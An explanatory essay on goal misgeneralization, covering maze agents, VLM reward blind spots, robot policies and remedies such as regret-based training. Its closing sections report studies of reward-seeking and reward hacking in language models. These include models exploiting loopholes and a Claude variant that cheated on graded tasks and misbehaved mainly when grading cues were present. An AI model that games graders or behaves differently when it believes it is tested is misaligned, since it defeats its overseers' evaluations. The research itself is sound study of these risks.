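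The explanation starts with how computers store pictures. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, and there is no separate signal for it. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, what it can detect afterwards depends on which grid it learned to use:

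| Grid the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible, and the line looks exactly like the training line | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both visible, and the line looks exactly like the training line |

An agent that relies on the green grid will go to the gem in the first test because it cannot see the red line. In the second test, the same agent may well choose the line. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that the agent prefers colour to shape, and someone who ran only the second would conclude the opposite.

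Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this explanation by having 100 new agents, trained on black backgrounds, choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that rely on the green grid should choose the green line in this test and the yellow gem over the red line in the other test. The two preferences were correlated, with one accounting for 56% of the variation in the other ($R^2 = 0.56$).

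The preference for colour came partly from how the images were encoded. If hue had been stored in its own grid, the same mazes and reward might have led to different goals. The backgrounds probably mattered too. The original game's textures are not equally bright in all three grids, and the researchers suspect that this pushed more agents towards the green grid. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

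The explanation is incomplete, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible in only one grid. They expected no conflict between colour and shape, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. In the red grid, the yellow line looks exactly like the training line, so it is odd that any agent preferred the gem, and the researchers do not explain why.

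The same agents also chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time. Accidental contact should not produce that preference unless the agents were steering around the other line. The researchers suggest that the agents may treat blue and green lines as walls. A yellow line contains green, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason.

### One agent in 512

In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, which gives the agents more ways to solve the same task. Each agent then took 11 tests with different pairs of objects and 1,000 mazes per test.

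One of these tests offered a white gem or a yellow line. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred the gem while also navigating well. This makes the original summary look even weaker, since agents had normally chosen the right colour in the wrong shape when offered a red line and a yellow gem. Two other agents didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue grid, and one did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single grid.

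With so many tests and several methods for finding outliers, the researchers were bound to find something unusual. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference in any one agent is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how often training produces such an agent. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even if the true rate is 1 in 512, a team that trains ten agents has a 2% chance of seeing one.

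### Equally good in training, different afterwards

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the same problem outside reinforcement learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. Such models can still behave very differently on other kinds of data. The researchers changed arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, and ran stress tests, which are designed to expose particular weaknesses. They found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

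They contrast this with structural failures, in which a model has to use a misleading feature to get the best score in training. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have lowered the score. Models trained the same way should share a structural fault, whereas underspecified models should differ from seed to seed.

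An exploited blind spot resembles a structural failure when the wrong outcome earns the most reward, as in World A. An untested blind spot is a case of underspecification. The mazes show why engineers cannot reliably distinguish the two by training several agents and seeing whether their behaviour differs. Langosco and colleagues saw a preference for yellow gems that looked uniform across several seeds. The disagreement between seeds became obvious only when Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the line from red to green. Agents that exploit an exact tie can also differ from seed to seed.

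### The same mazes with a reward blind to shape

These results are relevant to VLM rewards even though the maze reward was a correct, hand-written number. Suppose a VLM had given the agent the same 10 points for reaching any yellow object, whatever its shape. The training mazes contained no yellow gems, so the agent would have received the same rewards at the same moments. Each seed would then have produced the same agent as it did with the hand-written reward, by the proof given for World B.

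All the results for agents trained on yellow lines, including the differences between seeds, therefore also apply to an untested blind spot for shape. They apply equally to a reward that is blind to colour and gives 10 points for any line.

The choice of reward does matter if the designers later use that reward to choose among the trained agents. Suppose they wanted an agent that goes to lines, and they test all 100 agents with a green line and a yellow gem. The reward that is blind to shape gives 10 points for reaching the gem and none for reaching the line, so picking the highest-scoring agent would select against the agents that had learned the intended goal.

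The results could differ for robots trained with real VLM rewards. The maze reward was always 10, while a VLM's score for reaching the same yellow line might vary with the lighting or the wall behind it. This could make one grid easier to learn from than another. The maze agents also started from random weights and had only one task, whereas many robots start from a pretrained network and receive an instruction. Either difference could affect which goal they learn.

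No published experiment appears to have trained agents on a blind VLM reward both with and without the confusable alternative. The small maze could be used to test this by training a hundred agents with only yellow lines and another hundred with yellow gems as well, all on the same blind reward. At 40 minutes per run, this would take only about 133 hours of processor time, plus the time needed to compute the VLM's scores.

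### Crosses, diamonds and earlier goals

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger set of maze experiments, in which shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then continued training copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

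The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a more reliable choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, because each agent had seen only one object and never had to choose between objects.

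How much shape mattered depended on which shape it was. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. The researchers' model of these preferences describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros for its colour and shape. In its simplest form, the value of a new object after training on one goal is proportional to

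$$\phi_{\text{new}}^{\top} M \,\phi_{\text{goal}}$$

where $M$ is a table of numbers fitted to the agents' choices. Its entries for single features give their relative strengths, which are 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. After training on a red cross, the formula gives 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.1 for a red ring, so shape wins. After training on a red diamond, it gives 3.6 for a blue diamond and 4.1 for a red ring, so colour wins narrowly.

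Agents that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross also still valued blue objects and diamonds afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. An agent that already goes to red objects can find a red cross without paying much attention to its shape. If a blind spot is untested, the goal an agent learns may therefore depend on a task it trained on before the VLM reward was involved.

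The researchers trained each agent with only one seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. The number of different objects partly compensates, since an average over many agents depends less on any one run. But an individual agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, might show a different preference if it were retrained with another seed.

### Does an instruction or pretraining settle the goal?

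Starace's (2023) master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, explored whether a better description of the task might help. A reward is a single number, while a sentence such as "go to the line, whatever its colour" can rule out a rival goal directly. In the simplest VLM systems, though, only the reward model receives the sentence. Even when the agent receives it too, training might not require the agent to use it.

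*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why with a short inequality. Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, and let $H$ measure how uncertain one of them is when others are known. If the image almost determines the instruction, then $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, and

$$0 \;\leq\; H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\leq\; H(\ell \mid v) \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

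The middle difference is how much the instruction helps predict the right action. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore loses almost nothing in training. $\varepsilon$ is zero in the version of World B where the screw always holds the block mentioned second in the sentence.

Robots do behave this way, and most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model. These policies usually learn by copying demonstrations instead of from rewards, but the same problem arises when several rules fit the demonstrations equally well. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), researchers put the OpenVLA-OFT policy in familiar scenes with changed instructions. It carried out the new instruction in 0.4% of attempts and the task it had originally learned for the scene in 78.6%.

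An agent can also respond to the words in an instruction and still learn the wrong rule. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the robot model GR00T-N1.6 followed instructions about position every time, but instructions about colour only 5% of the time. It had learned to make a certain movement, such as moving down, when given the word "red", wherever the red object was.

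The inequality shows that a network loses little by ignoring the instruction, but it doesn't show that every network will ignore it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same demonstrations of two tasks. Each task had its own visual cue, which was a camera viewpoint in one experiment and a background colour in another. In the test, they swapped the cues and counted how often the robot attempted the task associated with the cue instead of the instructed task.

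| Policy | Followed the viewpoint | Followed the background |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on robot actions | 17% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older VLM | 45% | 100% |
| π0 | 99% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Pretraining clearly affected the choice. In the background experiment, pretraining on robot actions reduced the rate from 100% to 0% for otherwise identical networks. But a better VLM did not guarantee a better result. SmolVLA built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest average benchmark score among the VLMs tested, still often followed the viewpoint. Results varied between seeds here too, since the 17% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 28 points, which would fit two runs near zero and one near 50%.

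A robot can have a rate of 0% without doing as instructed. SmolVLA completed the task in only 10% of attempts when the viewpoints were swapped and 5% when the backgrounds were swapped. It mostly failed without pursuing the wrong task, which is a failure of competence rather than goal misgeneralization.

Gerigk and colleagues also changed the inductive bias directly. They added a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features, and trained the visual part of the network to make this difficult. The visual signal for the task kept shifting during training, which made the instruction a more reliable cue. This reduced the rate at which π0 followed the viewpoint from 99% to 0% and raised its success with swapped cues from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, the method worked with only two of three seeds.

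The researchers chose how strongly the classifier affects training by checking performance with swapped cues, so they had to know which cue to worry about and build the test for it. The method therefore seems to correct an agent's goal without adding the missing situations to the demonstrations, but still relies on them for tuning. Choosing the classifier's strength from ordinary training data alone remains an open problem.

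Pretraining can also draw an agent to things that its current task never rewarded. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to reach a goal in a grid that contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and in 67% when two paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on chests became attached to keys through its own rewards, so a record of those rewards would at least have suggested the attachment, but a record of this task would not.

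## Adding the missing situations to training

Engineers who suspect that an agent has learned the wrong goal usually try to add training situations in which that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues tested this remedy in CoinRun, where agents had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. They trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Agents trained with random placement in only 2% of levels ran past the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

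The levels already varied a great deal because a program generated each one with its own obstacles and monsters, so agents could not memorise a route. They learned to get through unfamiliar levels, but this variety did not help them learn about the coin as long as the coin was always at the right-hand end.

It is a little surprising that 2% was enough. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a policy that only runs and jumps to the right in *CoinRun* picks up a randomly placed coin by accident in 55.5% of levels. If that figure also holds for the levels that Langosco and colleagues used, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in fewer than half of the 2% of training levels where it was randomly placed. So it would lose under 1% of its total reward, and training was evidently sensitive to a loss that small.

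Agents trained on mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because heading for the corner was by then an imperfect strategy even in training. It probably didn't hurt performance much, since the corner was still close to the cheese.

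### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about how many such situations an agent needs. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the true one. A maze is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the rival goal falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. A share $\alpha$ of the training mazes and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment mazes are C-distinguishing.

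Their theorem about ordinary training covers the case described earlier, where $\alpha$ is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and training can end with a policy that pursues the rival goal. Under the theorem, such a policy can lose more than $\beta C$ in deployment. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.95$ and $C = 0.8$, it would lose at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.76 in deployment.

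The other theorem is about training against an adversary, a program that chooses the mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the agent has high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a maze, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $V^R$ the expected return under the reward $R$. The agent trains to keep its regret small even on the worst mix of mazes the adversary can find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, however much deployment differs from the original training mix.

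The agent can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in every maze, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes. If the agent can see only part of the maze, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

An adversary that minimised the agent's returns would work less well, because it could choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese. All policies fail equally in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing about which goal to pursue. Their regret is therefore zero, and maximising regret does not favour such mazes.

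### Mice that face an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both kinds of training in three grid games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the rival goal is to reach the dish. In the third, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

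With ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents in the corner and chest games pursued the wrong goal until the added situations made up about 10% of the mix. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. This may be because the dish and the cheese can both appear anywhere in the maze, so the mouse has to look for an object rather than go to a fixed location.

The experiments compared two adversaries. One replays the highest-regret levels it has already sampled, and the other also makes small random edits to them. In the corner game, agents trained against either adversary learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels.

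An adversary also needs an estimate of the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimates. The realistic one was the highest return any attempt had achieved in the level, and the ideal one came from a separate algorithm that solved the level. With the ideal estimate, the editing adversary prevented the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. With the realistic estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. High returns are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary passed over the distinguishing levels.

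None of these agents could learn from levels that never appeared. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so when the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the adversary could not produce any. When such edits were allowed, the editing adversary sometimes prevented the wrong goal even from a share of zero. In World B, such an edit would remove the screw.

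### Regret under a blind reward

All of this relies on what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "a reliable reward signal in favor of the true goal in distinguishing levels". A VLM reward with a blind spot breaks this assumption, and the regret formula then gives different results because it contains the training reward $R$.

In one scene from World A, both blocks are loose, the intended stack returns 0.590, and the reverse stack is quicker to build. The table shows the regret of an agent that always builds the intended stack and of one that always builds the reverse.

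| Reward | Agent builds red on blue | Agent builds blue on red |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.590 |
| Blind to the order | 0.139 | 0 |

With the perfect reward, an adversary facing an agent with the wrong goal will keep choosing scenes like this one until the agent changes. With the blind reward, pursuing the wrong goal incurs no regret here, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the scene. Building the intended stack does incur regret, because the agent could earn 0.139 more by building the reverse stack. An adversary that can edit scenes could increase that regret. If it added an obstacle that made the intended stack take 30 steps while the reverse stack still took 3, the regret would be about 0.69.

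The theorem still holds with the blind reward in place of the true one. It then guarantees an agent that is close to optimal under the blind reward in every scene, so the agent builds whichever stack is quicker.

Regret-based training differs most from ordinary training when loose blocks are rare. Suppose they appear in 2% of scenes, the rest are World B scenes, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average return. Under the blind reward, an agent that always builds the intended stack loses 0.139 in each scene with loose blocks, or less than 0.003 on average. Ordinary training could therefore end with this agent, but regret-based training could not, because a regret of 0.139 in even one scene exceeds the tolerance. This sensitivity to rare scenes makes the method good at correcting a wrong goal, but also at finding a blind spot and teaching the agent to exploit it.

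The same numbers give the thresholds for ordinary training. A perfect reward rules out the reverse stack once loose blocks appear in more than about 1.7% of scenes (0.01 divided by 0.590). The blind reward rules out the intended stack once they appear in more than about 7.2% (0.01 divided by 0.139). Between these thresholds, a perfect reward would have corrected the agent, but the blind reward permits either goal, so inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. If both stacks took equally long, the blind reward would permit either one no matter how often loose blocks appeared.

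Regret-based training is more useful when the reward is weak but still ranks the outcomes correctly. Suppose a better VLM gives the reverse stack a score of 0.75. That stack then returns 0.547, less than the intended stack's 0.590, so an agent that builds it has a regret of 0.044. Ordinary training would need loose blocks in about 23% of scenes to rule out the reverse stack at the same tolerance. An adversary could instead find the few scenes where the blocks are loose and repeat them.

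Intermittent errors cause a different problem, because the realistic estimate uses the highest return achieved so far. Suppose a VLM wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, independently of one another. After 50 attempts at an impossible scene, there is a 92% chance that it has accepted at least one. The scene then appears to have high regret, and the adversary may keep choosing it although the agent has nothing to learn there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used exact, hand-written rewards, so neither problem could appear in their experiments. It would be useful to repeat the dish game with a reward that is equal for the dish and the cheese.

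### When the exploit becomes visible

If engineers add loose blocks to World B but keep the blind reward, the agent can exploit the blind spot. An agent that already stacked whatever moved will keep doing so and now earn rewards for it. But if the agent had happened to learn to put red on blue, it may lose that goal, because stacking whatever moves earns more reward.

The engineers do gain something, because reverse stacks now appear in the training recordings. To notice these stacks, the engineers need a check that doesn't use the same VLM.

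They also need to watch the right recordings. If 1% of training scenes have loose blocks, someone who watches 60 random recordings has a 55% chance of seeing no such scene. If they watch 60 recordings of scenes with loose blocks, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reverse stack, even if the agent builds it in only 5% of them. An engineer who adds a new kind of scene should therefore label it so that people can check the agent's attempts at it separately.

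### Remedies that do not consult the reward

Another approach is to find out what the designer wants in the new situation without computing the training reward there. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with ACE, a proprietary algorithm that forms several hypotheses about the reward. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and stored the pictures from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these pictures with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between the candidates after looking at a high-scoring picture for each. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on the chosen reward.

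| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Only runs and jumps right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that maximises the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent trained after a person chose | 71.7% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 levels, so chance differences between levels are negligible, though differences between training runs may not be. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But the ordinary agent beat the simplest policy by less than 4 percentage points, mostly by avoiding obstacles better. One choice by a person raised that lead to 16 points.

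This approach could fix an untested blind spot. In World B every reward is correct, so "red on blue" is one of the hypotheses that fit the training rewards, and a person can pick it by looking at a picture of each stack. Nobody has to compute the VLM's score for the reverse stack. The approach fails in World A. Some reverse stacks have already earned a reward of 1 there, so "red on blue" no longer fits the training rewards, and a method that keeps only the hypotheses that fit will discard it.

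The agent that averaged its two candidates needed no human help, but averaging is less dependable. Suppose the candidates for World B are "red on blue" and "any stack". With both blocks loose, the intended stack satisfies both candidates and returns 0.590, while the reverse stack satisfies only one and returns 0.365 on average, so the agent builds the intended stack. If the candidates are instead "red on blue" and "cover the block in the centre", and the red block is in the centre, each stack satisfies one candidate. The intended stack then returns 0.295 on average and the reverse stack 0.365, so the agent builds the wrong one because it is quicker.

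*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) uses a language model in place of a person. The researchers trained a mouse with the cheese in an upper-right region, as in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 recorded attempts and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, it answered that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The example was already well known by then, so GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have contained it.

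GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, and the researchers collected 158 attempts in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 then chose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. It favoured the attempt shown second, choosing it in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the last third of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes.

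The mouse found cheese in new places more often for seven of the ten region sizes. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same spot. This is consistent with the argument about World B. The researchers describe training one agent with each method, so the results for particular sizes may be partly due to chance.

GPT-4 received the mazes as text, with the route as a list of coordinates, so it could compare the position of the cheese with the end of the route without interpreting an image. In a simulator, engineers could also give a judge the positions of both blocks as text. On a real table, they would first need a reliable way to measure those positions.

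The agent can also ask for help after deployment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with CoinRun agents that can call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, and compares several rules for when to ask. Help consistently improved performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made a mistake. The researchers found evidence that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. A coin in an unusual place therefore gave the agent no sign that the situation was unfamiliar.

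An arm from World B might have the same difficulty. If its network represents only which block can move, a scene with two loose blocks may look unusual, but a scene where the screw holds the red block instead may not. In World A, asking for help is even less likely to work, because the agent has built reverse stacks many times and they are familiar to it.

### Looking for ties before training

Engineers can also look for blind spots without training an agent. They list pairs of outcomes the reward should separate, make pictures of each, and compare the reward's scores. Like the sample for an EPIC distance, the list can include outcomes that are impossible in training. In World B, someone would unscrew the blue block, build both stacks by hand, and photograph each under several kinds of lighting.

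In World A, the reverse stack is quicker to build, so it needs to score less than 0.81 times as much as the intended stack, not just lower. A VLM that gives 0.80 to the intended stack and 0.70 to the reverse one ranks them correctly, but the ratio of 0.875 is too high.

The method's weakness is that nobody can list every pair that matters, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of objects and steps. Some pairs are easy to generate from the task sentence by exchanging its nouns, moving its adjectives or leaving out a step. A language model can suggest others, much as GPT-4 did for the cheese. A rule like "cover the block in the centre" is harder to find this way because it depends on how the training scenes look, and the task sentence doesn't mention the centre.

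A search like this finds the tie, but breaking it may require a second camera, as with the reaching arm, or a different judge. The table lists what each remedy can do on its own.

| Remedy | Untested blind spot | Exploited blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the reward | No effect until training includes the missing situations | Removes the incentive for the wrong outcome |
| Add the missing situations | Lets the agent exploit the blind spot | Gives the agent more practice at the exploit |
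| Add situations that an adversary selects by regret | Finds the blind spot faster and rewards its use | Strengthens the exploit |
| Form several hypotheses and ask a person | Can recover the intended goal | The intended goal no longer fits the rewards |
| Ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations | Helps if the agent detects that the situation is new | The situation is familiar |
| Compare pairs of outcomes before training | Finds ties that somebody thinks to test | Finds ties that somebody thinks to test |

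### Broad training and reward-seeking

Adding situations to training cannot rule out one of the rival goals that fit World B, which is to reach any picture that earns a reward of 1. A new scene can separate "stack whatever moves" from "red on blue" because a good reward scores them differently. But no scene can make an agent lose reward by pursuing it, whether the reward is good or bad.

For a simple robot arm this hardly matters, since its network may have no representation of a reward separate from the stack. It matters more for language models, which can reason about how someone will grade their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention the CoinRun agent as a famous case of right outputs for wrong reasons, and look for something similar in OpenAI's o3. They took versions from different stages of one training run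 without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader wanted.

More varied training could increase this tendency. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

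A calculation cruder than either model shows why this might happen. Suppose an agent can succeed at each task either through a habit specific to that task or through reward-seeking, which means working out what earns reward. Each habit starts 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and each round of practice multiplies the strength of any strategy that works in that task by 1.1. After 100 rounds on one task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong. If the 100 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit gets 10 rounds of practice while reward-seeking gets all 100, and reward-seeking ends up about five times as strong as any of the habits.

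The intended goal can also be a general strategy. A model that tries to do what its users want would get practice in all ten tasks too, if that earns the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related point about training methods that help good motives do nearly as well as any other. It describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

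A flawed reward gives reward-seeking an advantage over the intended goal. Suppose one of the ten tasks rewards a wrong outcome more than the right one, as in World A. The intended goal then works fully in only nine tasks, while reward-seeking works in all ten. In the calculation above, this difference of 10 rounds makes reward-seeking 2.6 times stronger relative to the intended goal, and flaws in three tasks make it about 17 times stronger. Broad training still weakens narrow goals such as running right. But if the VLM that scores all the tasks has blind spots in many of them, more varied tasks also create more cases where the intended goal earns less than reward-seeking.

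Experiments with language models partly support this worry. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a faulty measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test by Højmark and colleagues on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are evidence against the idea that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

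Even if broad training on faulty rewards teaches a model to exploit them, the habit may not extend to everything it does. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on many graded tasks. On tasks that didn't involve grading, benchmarks or hacking, it behaved no worse than the regular version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things when the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, so a safety test without those cues would have missed the problem.
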